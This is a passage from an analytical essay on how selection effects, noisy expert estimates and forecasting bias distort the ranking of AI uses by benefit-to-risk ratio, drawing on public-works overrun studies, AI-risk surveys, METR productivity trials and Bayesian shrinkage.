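There is a good argument for the opposite view when a donor is spending money. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* originally recommended dividing expected cost by expected effect, but was revised after readers objected. The revised post describes an intervention that saves one life each time and is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $1,990. The expected cost is $1,000 per life. But a donor with $6,000 could pay for the intervention 600 times, 6 times or about 3 times, depending on the price. That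 averages about 203 lives, or $30 per life, so the donor should use the expected number of lives saved per dollar.

A commenter on EdoArad's post says the right calculation depends on whether the total cost is known in advance. The donor will spend $6,000 whatever the price turns out to be. Someone who commits to a whole project without knowing its cost should divide the expected effect by the expected cost.

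Permitting an AI use is much more like the second case. A regulator can't allow tutoring until its accumulated risk reaches exactly one in a million and then stop it, because nobody can track that risk the way a donor tracks a bank balance. The regulator chooses how widely to allow the use, and the risk follows from that choice. The expected ratio would matter only if monitoring revealed the true risk early enough for the regulator to expand the safe uses and restrict the dangerous ones.

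### Ranking by net benefit instead

A decision-maker can avoid division by giving risk a weight and ranking uses by net benefit, which is benefit minus the weight times risk. The weight is the amount of benefit that would offset one unit of risk. *Net Health Benefits* proposed a similar measure for medical treatments because confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are unsuitable in many situations. According to *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, analysts can calculate a confidence interval for net benefit without the technical difficulties of a ratio.

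A price of 5 billion dollars per one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe selects the same three uses from the earlier table as the risk budget did. At that price, tutoring's true net benefit is 20 − 5, or 15 billion dollars. If analysts underestimate its risk by a factor of ten, its estimated net benefit rises to 19.5 billion. If they underestimate it by a factor of a thousand, the estimated net benefit rises to 19.995 billion, while the estimated ratio rises from 20 to 20,000. However small the risk estimate, the estimated net benefit can't exceed the estimated benefit. If the estimates of benefit and risk are right on average, the estimated net benefit is also right on average before anyone selects among the uses.

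Net benefit also works correctly with ranges. At the same price, the chemistry assistant has an expected net benefit of 20 − 5 × 5.05, or about −5 billion, so the decision-maker should refuse it. Its expected ratio of 101 would lead to approval because it is far above the price of 5.

*Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties* (Andrews, 2025) compares the two methods for a committee that must approve or reject one health technology. If the committee averages over its uncertainty, the two methods can lead to different decisions only when the denominator is uncertain. Andrews divides cost by benefit, so an uncertain benefit makes the average cost per unit of benefit look too high. If the uncertainties are independent, a committee using the ratio may reject a technology that it should approve, but it will never approve one that it should reject. Andrews also checked about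 42 million combinations of data and probabilities and found no exception. In a benefit-to-risk ratio, risk is the denominator, so by the same mathematics an uncertain risk makes the expected ratio too high, which favors approval.

But switching from the ratio to net benefit does not help if analysts have only one figure for benefit and one for risk. Estimated benefit exceeds price times estimated risk exactly when the estimated ratio exceeds the price, so both methods approve the same uses. Suppose a use has a benefit of 60 billion and a true risk of 18 chances per million, but analysts estimate the risk at 2 per million. At a price of 5 billion per chance in a million, both methods approve the use, because its estimated net benefit is 50 billion and its estimated ratio is 30 billion. Its true net benefit is −30 billion, and its true ratio is about 3.3 billion, which is below the price.

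Ranking by net benefit also requires a suitable price for risk. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) gives the same advice as Weinstein and Zeckhauser for a fixed budget, but notes that some ranking formulas in use subtract costs instead of dividing by them. In the four-use table, at a price of one billion dollars per chance in a million, software repair has the highest net benefit, at 55 billion dollars, and automated AI research comes second, at 50 billion. Using the risk budget of 6.1 in that order would yield about 62 billion dollars of benefit, compared with 100 billion from ranking by ratio, even though every figure is exact.

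Ranking options by a difference doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems in which a language model proposes several changes and the system selects the one with the largest measured gain over the current version. The paper proves that this gain, which is a difference, still overstates the true gain on average. The average overstatement is the standard deviation of the measured gains, times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are proposed changes, times the fraction of the variance in measured gains that comes from noise.

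When uses are ranked by net benefit, the price put on risk determines how much of the winner's error comes from benefit and how much from risk. Suppose ten equally good uses have normal errors on the ordinary scale, with a standard deviation of 6 billion dollars for benefit and 0.4 chances per million for risk. At a price of 5 billion dollars per chance in a million, the standard deviation for risk is equivalent to 2 billion dollars. The winner's net benefit is then overestimated by 9.7 billion on average, with about 8.8 billion from overestimated benefit and 1 billion from underestimated risk. At a higher price, more of the error would come from risk.

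## Is the disappointment due to selection or to biased estimators?

Governments often rank roads, railways and other public works by benefit per unit of cost, which is close to ranking AI uses by benefit per unit of risk. Forecasts for public works are easier to check, because people eventually find out what a project cost and how many people used it. Most projects cost more than forecast, and many have fewer users than forecast. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because forecasters are biased or because governments choose projects with favorable forecasts.

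### Overruns in public works

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected data on 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, including dams, railways, roads and bridges. They compared each result with the forecast the government had when it decided to build. Costs averaged 39% above forecast, and benefits averaged 6% below. Railways did worse, with costs 40% above forecast and 34% fewer passengers than expected. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that typical benefit-cost ratios are overestimated by 50 to 200%, depending on the type of project, although their averages for roads imply only about 29%.

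They argue that noise can't explain this, because random errors would cancel out. Forecasters did not, on average, overestimate costs or underestimate benefits for any of the eight types of project, and the errors did not shrink over 86 years. They attribute the errors to optimism, which is unintentional, and "strategic misrepresentation", which is deliberate. In one of their examples, a chief executive blamed a high-speed railway's overrun on delays, unexpected geology and inflation. They replied that the company had been optimistic about all three, unless it had misrepresented them on purpose. Flyvbjerg (2013) adds in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that promoters have an incentive to make their projects look good on paper.

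In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024) objects to a different part of the argument. The database covers construction costs and demand in the first year of operation, but leaves out running costs, later demand and effects on people who don't use the project. It can therefore show that projects were more expensive and less used than expected, but not that they were a waste of money. Välilä simulated projects with average overruns and shortfalls, a 25-year life and a range of assumptions about discount rates and expected benefits. About 87% were still worth more than they cost. For bus rapid transit, the type with the worst forecasts, the figure was 51%. The simulations also leave out many costs and benefits, so they show only that a project can have large forecast errors and still be worthwhile.

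### How selection alone can produce the pattern

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, accept that some promoters deceive, but argue that overruns among completed projects don't prove deception, because honest forecasts would lead to overruns too.

In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, each project has a true payoff and a forecast, which equals the true payoff plus noise. The forecasts are right on average across all candidates. A project goes ahead if its forecast is high enough, but other influences, such as politics, can also affect the decision. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that the forecasts for accepted projects are too high on average as long as forecasts have some effect on which projects go ahead. This extends Marks's satisficer's curse to decisions that depend only partly on the estimates.

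Flyvbjerg and Bester concede, in describing their data, that if governments carry out only the policies that look favourable on paper, the record will lean towards overestimated benefits and underestimated costs even when the estimates are honest. They add that this is hard to correct for because an unbuilt project has no final cost. Flyvbjerg had similarly observed in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that, other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those with the largest errors in their favour.

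Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be using the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the planners' figures as the true benefits and costs, multiplied each by a random error, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratios. They chose the errors so that the estimated ratio was right on average before selection, which removes the inflation that comes from dividing by a noisy number.

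When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, or 30% of the true figure, the chosen projects' costs were underestimated and their benefits overestimated by about 15% each. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both figures rose to about 30%. In another simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and one project in ten selected, final costs were almost 40% above the estimates and benefits were overestimated by almost 30%. So selection alone can produce a cost overrun as large as the one Flyvbjerg and Bester found, and a bigger benefit shortfall.

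The weak point is that Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the noise levels. They could not measure the noise directly because they had no data on both forecasts and outcomes for rejected projects. On the other hand, the planners' figures that they treated as true were also estimates, so part of the variation between them must have been noise. The real projects were probably more alike than the simulated ones, and in the simulations selection caused larger errors when the projects were more alike.

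Even with noisy estimates, choosing by ratio remained far better than choosing at random. The average true ratio of the 100 selected projects fell only slowly as the noise increased. Asplund and Eliasson (2016), in *Does uncertainty make cost-benefit analyses pointless?*, reached a similar conclusion about cost-benefit analysis under several kinds of uncertainty.

### Does a stricter cutoff always make the error larger?

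A government that keeps being disappointed might demand a higher ratio before it approves anything. Eliasson and Fosgerau say this will increase the average error among accepted projects, but their proof is incomplete.

The proof holds a project's true payoff fixed and raises the cutoff. The project then needs a higher forecast to be accepted, so its average error, if accepted, rises. This is correct for each project separately, but a higher cutoff also changes which projects are accepted. A larger share of them now have high true payoffs, and another result in the same paper is that the average error falls as the true payoff rises, because these projects need less overestimation to pass. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the proof includes only the first.

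When the errors are normal and added to the true payoff, and the cutoff is strict, there is an exact formula for the outcome:

average error among accepted projects = (variance of the noise) × (density of estimates at the cutoff) / (share of estimates above the cutoff)

The density is the share of estimates close to the cutoff, per unit of payoff. Once the cutoff is past the bulk of the estimates, raising it lowers both the density and the share of estimates above the cutoff. The average error grows only if that share falls faster, in proportion, than the density does.

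The table compares two invented sets of projects. Both have an average true payoff of 2, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the first set, true payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, they have a heavy tail, with one project in x² having a true payoff above x. For example, one in four is above 2 and one in a hundred is above 10.

| Cutoff | Average error, bell-shaped payoffs | Average error, heavy-tailed payoffs |
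|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 4.12 | 0.21 |

With bell-shaped payoffs, the error keeps growing with the cutoff, as Eliasson and Fosgerau say, but with heavy-tailed payoffs it peaks at a cutoff of about 3 and then shrinks. A forecast of 10 in the heavy-tailed set is nearly always for an exceptional project, because true payoffs near 10 are much more common than errors large enough to raise an ordinary project's forecast to 10.

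This exception is narrower for ratios. Errors in a ratio tend to multiply, so the formula applies to the ratio's logarithm, and the logarithm of a heavy-tailed quantity usually has a much lighter tail. If the true ratios followed the same one-in-x² rule and the error in the logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.5, a stricter cutoff would raise the typical overstatement towards a factor of about 1.65, where it would level off. The overstatement would shrink only if the true ratios were spread over so many orders of magnitude that even their logarithms had a heavy tail.

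A larger average error isn't a reason to avoid a strict cutoff, since the projects that pass it are still better on average. But the government can't expect a stricter cutoff to make the forecasts of accepted projects more accurate.

### Evidence from Sweden and the development banks

The timing of cost increases gives some clues to their cause. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Their estimated costs had risen by almost 60% on average by the time they were ready for construction. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were only 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead decision.

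The Swedish government can drop a project at several stages, but it rarely drops one that is already in the plan, so the early estimates decide what gets built. We would therefore expect selection at this stage to cause disappointment. But promoters also have the most to gain from misreporting at this stage, so the timing fits both explanations. Eliasson adds a third explanation, that the projects themselves change as planners add features and landowners and municipalities demand extras in return for their cooperation.

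Honest forecasters can also be biased without being optimistic. Half of the Swedish projects had early cost increases of 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero, but a minority became vastly more expensive. Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect the most likely cost. When a few projects can cost far more than that and none can cost equally far below it, the average cost is higher than the most likely cost, so estimates of the most likely cost are too low on average even before anyone selects projects.

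Development banks have a better record. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) compared forecast and recalculated rates of return for 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The average return on World Bank road projects was forecast at 35.6% and recalculated at 37.6%, and no group of projects showed a statistically significant shortfall. The recalculations come from the banks' own reports about a year after completion, so they still depend partly on forecasts of later traffic.

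Parra López's explanation is that these banks appraise projects that others sponsor, and must publish a second evaluation afterwards. Elsewhere, a ministry often sponsors, finances and appraises the same project. Parra López infers that the bias found elsewhere is mainly strategic misrepresentation, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the banks' rules cause their better results.

I think the inference is too quick. Selection causes little error when most options are far above the acceptance threshold. The banks typically required a return of 12%, and average forecasts in the main groups ranged from 20 to 36%, so most projects would have passed even without a lucky error. A ministry choosing a few projects from a long list would face a much larger selection effect, even if it were just as honest.

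The banks' forecasts were also noisy. On average, Asian Development Bank road schemes whose forecast return was less than 2 percentage points above the required rate did 90% better than forecast, while those that cleared it by 24 to 36 points did 46% worse. Noise alone would produce a pattern like this, since the highest forecasts tend to be too high and the lowest too low. If appraisers had inflated the forecasts for weak projects to get them just above the required rate, we would expect the opposite pattern.

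### Uniform uplifts

Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend reference class forecasting, which corrects new forecasts by the average error in similar past projects. Britain and Denmark have made this method mandatory for some public investments. If railways have cost 40% more than forecast, the planner adds a 40% "uplift" to the estimate for the next one.

An uplift makes budgets more realistic whichever explanation is right, because the past errors of accepted projects reflect both selection and any bias. But Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same uplift to every project can't change the ranking. Uplifts improve the choice of projects only if they differ between classes, for instance when forecasts for railways are known to be worse than those for roads.

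The same holds for AI uses. Doubling every risk in the earlier example of four uses left their order unchanged and only reduced how much the budget would cover. Raising every risk estimate by the same factor might be a sensible precaution, but it would not lower the rank of a use that was near the top only because someone had missed one of its dangers.

An uplift may also fail if the forecasters are dishonest. Parra López argues that it leaves their incentives unchanged, so a promoter who expects officials to add 40% can start from a lower figure. An uplift calculated from accepted projects can also be too large, because it corrects every candidate's estimate for an error concentrated in the accepted ones.

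### How to tell the causes apart

The most useful evidence would be a record of forecasts made before selection, including those for rejected options. Suppose final costs would have averaged 10% above forecast for all the candidates, but averaged 40% above forecast for the ones the government accepted. Bias would then account for 10 percentage points of the overrun, and selection for the other 30.

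In the public-works dispute, Eliasson's Swedish data come closest to this because they begin before the final decision, but they leave out candidates that never entered the plan. Data on completed projects alone provide a weaker test. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that, with additive noise, the forecast error should shrink as the actual payoff grows. But the same pattern would appear if every promoter also exaggerated by the same amount, so finding it would not rule out bias.

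Even a full list of forecasts lacks outcomes for the rejected options. A government could build a few projects chosen by lottery, but this would be expensive. It could also look for decisions that did not depend on the forecasts. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) report that a higher estimated return made a Swedish project more likely to enter the transport agency's proposal, but was not correlated with its chances of entering the final programme, which politicians decide. Among projects that reached the politicians, the forecast errors of those chosen should therefore be similar to the errors of those refused. Comparing the two stages would help locate the selection effect, but it would not remove the selection already made inside the agency.

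Even a complete record would not entirely separate selection from misreporting, because selection favours whoever misreports most. Suppose all projects are equally good and there is no noise, but half of the promoters exaggerate benefits by 20% and the rest are honest. The average exaggeration on the full list is 10%. If the government accepts only the best-looking half, it accepts only exaggerated projects, and the average rises to 20%. Half of the final error comes from selection, yet all of it would disappear if the promoters were honest. Detecting this would require a record that names the person or organisation behind each forecast, so that someone could compare forecasters' errors over many projects.

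### AI developers as estimators

A developer that estimates the benefits and risks of its own product is in much the same position as a ministry that appraises its own railway. It earns the revenue if the product is approved, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. It therefore has a reason to overstate the benefit and understate the risk, the same errors that selection favours. Developers have little reason to exaggerate the danger of the particular use they want approved, though they may sometimes have reasons to exaggerate how dangerous their technology is in general, perhaps to impress investors with its power.

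Selection can also happen inside the company, before a regulator sees any estimates. Suppose a developer honestly assesses the ten equally good uses from the earlier example and asks permission for the one with the best estimated ratio. That estimate will typically be about 11 times too high. A regulator who discovered the error might suspect deceit, and a developer who had lied could blame selection. To have a chance of distinguishing selection from deceit, the regulator would need all ten estimates, dated before the company made its choice.

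It would also need something to compare the estimates with. A railway's final cost is known within a few years, but years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about a risk of a few chances per million. Benefits are easier to check, at least roughly, through sales and usage. Risk estimates would have to be compared with later, more thorough analyses, or with smaller, more frequent events, such as safeguard failures.

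The right response to the error depends on its cause. Flyvbjerg and Bester want to reward forecasters who get their estimates right and punish those who don't, which makes sense if the forecasters are careless or dishonest. If the error comes from selection, the same policy would punish honest analysts because a company or regulator had picked their most favourable estimates. Judging each analyst on all of their estimates, including those for uses that were never approved, could make the policy fairer.

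## How noisy are estimates of AI's risks and benefits?

The noisier the estimates, the more selection can distort a ranking. There has been no AI catastrophe to check forecasts against, so the evidence on risk is mostly experts' judgments and how much they differ. A few experiments on benefits show that people can be wrong even about whether an effect is positive.

### A risk estimate built from parts

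One of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI risk comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model treats expected yearly damage as a product of four factors:

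yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To succeed, an attacker has to break into a network, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and so on, and failure at any step ends the attack. The model therefore also calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before.

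Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is then $20 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million.

Errors multiply in the same way. If an analyst overestimates each of ten factors by 50%, the total will be 58 times too high. If each error instead has a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is a factor of 3.6. But independence is doubtful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume it, even though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total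 would be a factor of 20. SaferAI's method deals with part of this problem by taking all the factors in each simulation run from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces a very high total.

### How far apart nine experts were

SaferAI obtained human estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in which moderately skilled criminals attack small companies with ransomware. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They imagined AI systems that could solve increasingly hard tasks from two hacking benchmarks, and estimated how each system would change each factor. Each expert made about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

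The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be because a probability can't exceed one. If so, the narrower spread is little reassurance that estimates of a catastrophe's probability are precise enough for a benefit-to-risk ratio. Estimates of one in a million and one in ten thousand differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the ratio depends on the relative difference between them, which is a factor of a hundred.

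Uncertainty about total damage also grew with AI capability. The experts' estimates had such a long upper tail that the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. The expected damage therefore depended heavily on a minority of very pessimistic results. Murray and colleagues add that people struggle to judge extreme events intuitively, and that the study's method may not capture those events well.

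The experts' error ranges were an inconsistent sign of how far their best guesses were from the group's. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to a factor, however hard the task.

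Asking people is slow, so SaferAI also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk that people estimated could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed more than the people did, and did not become steadily more uncertain as AI capability increased.

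A range that is too narrow can also lower the estimate itself. In the espionage scenario, the simulated experts' figures implied that the best AI of late 2025 would reduce the risk. They slightly lowered several factors on the grounds that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and these small reductions had a large effect on the total. Part of the drop was also statistical, because the simulated experts replaced some lopsided, long-tailed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which reduced the average.

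Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help set priorities, because comparisons between risks may hold even when the totals are wrong. Whether they do depends on the kind of errors in the estimates.

### Asking 272 experts about 24 risks

Another approach is to ask experts about catastrophe directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

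These five risks have the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, if companies and governments take no new measures.

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
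| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are nearly tied, and the intervals for the probabilities overlap, so another panel of similar experts could easily rank the five differently.

The interval from 16.9 to 26.4% shows roughly how much the average might change if the researchers repeated the study with other experts of the same kind. Individual answers varied far more. If all of the roughly 120 participants who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated it, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between their answers. The interval is also not a range that probably contains the true probability, since surveying four times as many experts would narrow it to about 19 to 24% even if they all made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

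Experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. For most risks, the median expected harm was around the middle level (1 to 99 deaths, for physical harm), but experts differed sharply on how likely the worst level was. They also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, than about cybercrime.

The average also depends on who is on the panel. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster tend to see AI as a tool that someone can always switch off, while those in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Field notes that prominent researchers' estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI run from almost zero to 99%. Field also cites an earlier and much larger survey by AI Impacts, in which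 about 40% of the researchers gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance.

Suppose half of a 120-person panel says 40% and the other half says 3%. The average is 21.5%, an estimate nobody on the panel gave, and its 95% confidence interval is about 18 to 25%. The average would be 31% if three quarters of the panel came from the more worried group and 12% if only one quarter did, both outside that interval. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may lean towards worry, since people who respond to surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

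The forecasting tournaments they cite gave much lower numbers. In one, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but these were for a catastrophe with 800 million deaths rather than one million. Some of the gap between 0.35% and 21.5% comes from asking a different question, and it isn't clear how much of the rest is disagreement about AI.

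None of these figures can be used directly in a risk budget. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and adding those chances would give a total above 100%. The categories overlap (an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs in at least two), and the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. The study also divides risk by type of harm, but a risk budget needs it divided by use.

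### Why disagreement does not measure error

There are no outcomes to check the estimates against, and the spread of expert opinion can be far smaller than the error if the experts share a mistake. Suppose each expert's estimate of a risk contains an individual error with a standard deviation of a factor of 3, and the whole panel also shares an error with a standard deviation of a factor of 5. Averaging nine experts on a logarithmic scale shrinks the individual errors to a factor of 1.4, and averaging 900 shrinks them to a factor of 1.04. But the total error, which includes the shared error, only falls from a factor of 5.2 with nine experts to a factor of 5.0 with 900.

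The estimates from SaferAI's models could share mistakes. The models assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences, so the estimates would all be too high if safeguards worked or defenders adapted. But Jackson and colleagues argue that models of this type cover only some of the ways harm could happen, which would make their totals too low. Discussion between experts can correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread a mistake, so agreement among nine people after a workshop is weaker evidence than nine people reaching the same figure separately.

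The spread can also be larger than the error, because experts may be answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues' definition of catastrophe covered deaths, money, democracy and several other kinds of harm. A participant who thought about a 100-billion-dollar loss and one who thought about a million deaths could give very different probabilities even if they agreed about what AI will do. They also asked about a future with "pragmatic" safety measures without specifying the measures, so participants may have imagined different policies.

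Outcomes are the only direct test of error, but Jackson and colleagues observe that waiting for a catastrophe to validate a model would defeat its purpose. Some parts of a model can be tested earlier. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, reviewers can see that something is wrong. They add that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. This limit is loose, because ten years without an attack rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26% at 95% confidence, assuming the probability is constant.

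### Expected and measured benefits

Researchers can compare forecasts of some benefits with measured results. The best-known comparison is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks in projects the programmers knew well. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster*, the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Outside experts had also expected AI to speed up the work.

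Mistaking a negative benefit for a positive one is worse for a ranking than misjudging a benefit by some factor, because it puts a harmful use on the list of beneficial ones. Lognormal error can't describe this mistake, since multiplying a negative benefit by a positive factor never makes it positive. Models with lognormal errors in benefit therefore apply only to uses whose benefits are known to be positive.

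The trial was small and tested the tools of early 2025, so it is better evidence of how wrong forecasts can be than of what AI does for programmers now. A larger experiment began that August. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. The people who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. This selection bias works in the opposite direction to the optimizer's curse, which pushes the chosen estimate up.

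The programmers' forecasts did contain some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the newer data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted large savings. Someone who used AI only on those tasks would have gained more than someone who picked tasks at random, though probably much less than the programmers had predicted.

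People report far larger benefits from AI than either experiment measured. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Participants thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, but METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported.

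Counting output gives higher figures still. Contributors at Anthropic produced eight times as much code after adopting AI, and METR (2026) published a formula for converting this into a gain in research productivity. The eightfold figure overstates that gain because coding is only part of a researcher's work, and people do more of it when it becomes easier. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the formula gives an overall gain of about 2.8 times. If it took a quarter, the gain is about 1.7 times. In contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of working days whose output would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, so the result also depends on how accurate their estimates are.

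A benefit estimate for AI programming depends heavily on whether it counts lines of code, hours or value. If analysts measure one use by its output and another by its value, the first may rank higher for that reason alone. A national estimate in dollars also requires forecasts of how many people will use AI this way and what they will do with the time they save, and the trials did not test those forecasts.

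### Errors that all uses share

Some errors affect every use at once. Suppose the four uses from the earlier example (drug design, tutoring, software repair and automated AI research) all run on the same base model, the general-purpose AI system that developers build products on. If analysts think the base model is ten times safer than it is, they will underestimate all four risks by a factor of ten. The ranking stays the same, but the three uses that seemed to fit a risk budget of 6.1 chances per million actually add 61 chances per million.

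The error cancels only if it multiplies every risk by the same factor. The table compares this case with two others. In one, analysts have overlooked a danger that adds two chances in a million to the risk of each use. In the other, the base model is much better at hacking than they thought, which makes software repair ten times riskier and leaves the other uses unchanged. All ratios are in billions of dollars per chance in a million.

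| | As estimated | All risks ten times higher | Two chances per million added to each | Only software repair ten times riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | 200 | 20 | 9.5 | 200 |
| Tutoring | 20 | 2 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Software repair | 12 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Automated AI research | 2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Total risk of the first three uses | 6.1 | 61 | 12.1 | 51.1 |

If the overlooked danger adds two chances per million to each risk, it triples tutoring's risk but raises software repair's by only 40%, so software repair overtakes tutoring. If the base model is unexpectedly good at hacking, software repair falls from third place to last. Misjudging the base model can therefore distort the ranking as well as the total if the model's flaws matter more for some uses than others.

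Errors that are separate for each use scramble the ranking but mostly cancel in the total. Suppose 100 uses are equally risky, and the estimates of their risk are right on average but have separate errors with a standard deviation of a factor of three. The estimate of their total risk then has a standard deviation of only about 15%. The errors no longer cancel if a decision-maker picks the uses that look safest, because those are the uses whose risks were underestimated. A shared error of a factor of three makes the total wrong by a factor of three, however many uses there are and whichever ones the decision-maker picks.

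This gives some support to Murray and colleagues' view that comparisons may be more trustworthy than totals. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about combining models, since two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safety measures in the same order. A shared ranking is useful to someone choosing between measures, but it does not show that either total is right, and both rankings could be wrong for the same reason.

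The ranking also depends on whether analysts assess every use in the same way. If simulated experts understate quantities by about the same proportion for every use, the ranking still holds. But if people assess one use and simulated experts assess another, the second may look safer only because the assessors differed.

Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement between experts applies to all uses alike by asking the same experts about many uses. If an expert's estimates are all about five times higher than the panel's, that difference doesn't affect the expert's ranking. The disagreement left after removing each expert's general level of worry would be about particular uses, and only that part can change their order. Field's two clusters suggest that general attitudes to AI account for much of the disagreement about catastrophe, but that survey did not cover individual uses.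 This method also would not reveal a mistake about a particular use that the whole panel shared.

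## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct the estimates?

Analysts who know roughly how noisy their estimates are can correct for the noise before anyone ranks the uses. Smith and Winkler recommend a correction called shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the value analysts would have expected before they studied that use. Noisier estimates move further.

### The weighted average

The correction starts from a prior, the distribution of true values that analysts expect in a group of uses before they study any one of them. Suppose the true yearly benefits in some group follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 billion dollars and a standard deviation of 10 billion. Each estimate equals the true benefit plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same standard deviation. An analyst estimates one use's benefit at 50 billion, 30 billion above the group's mean.

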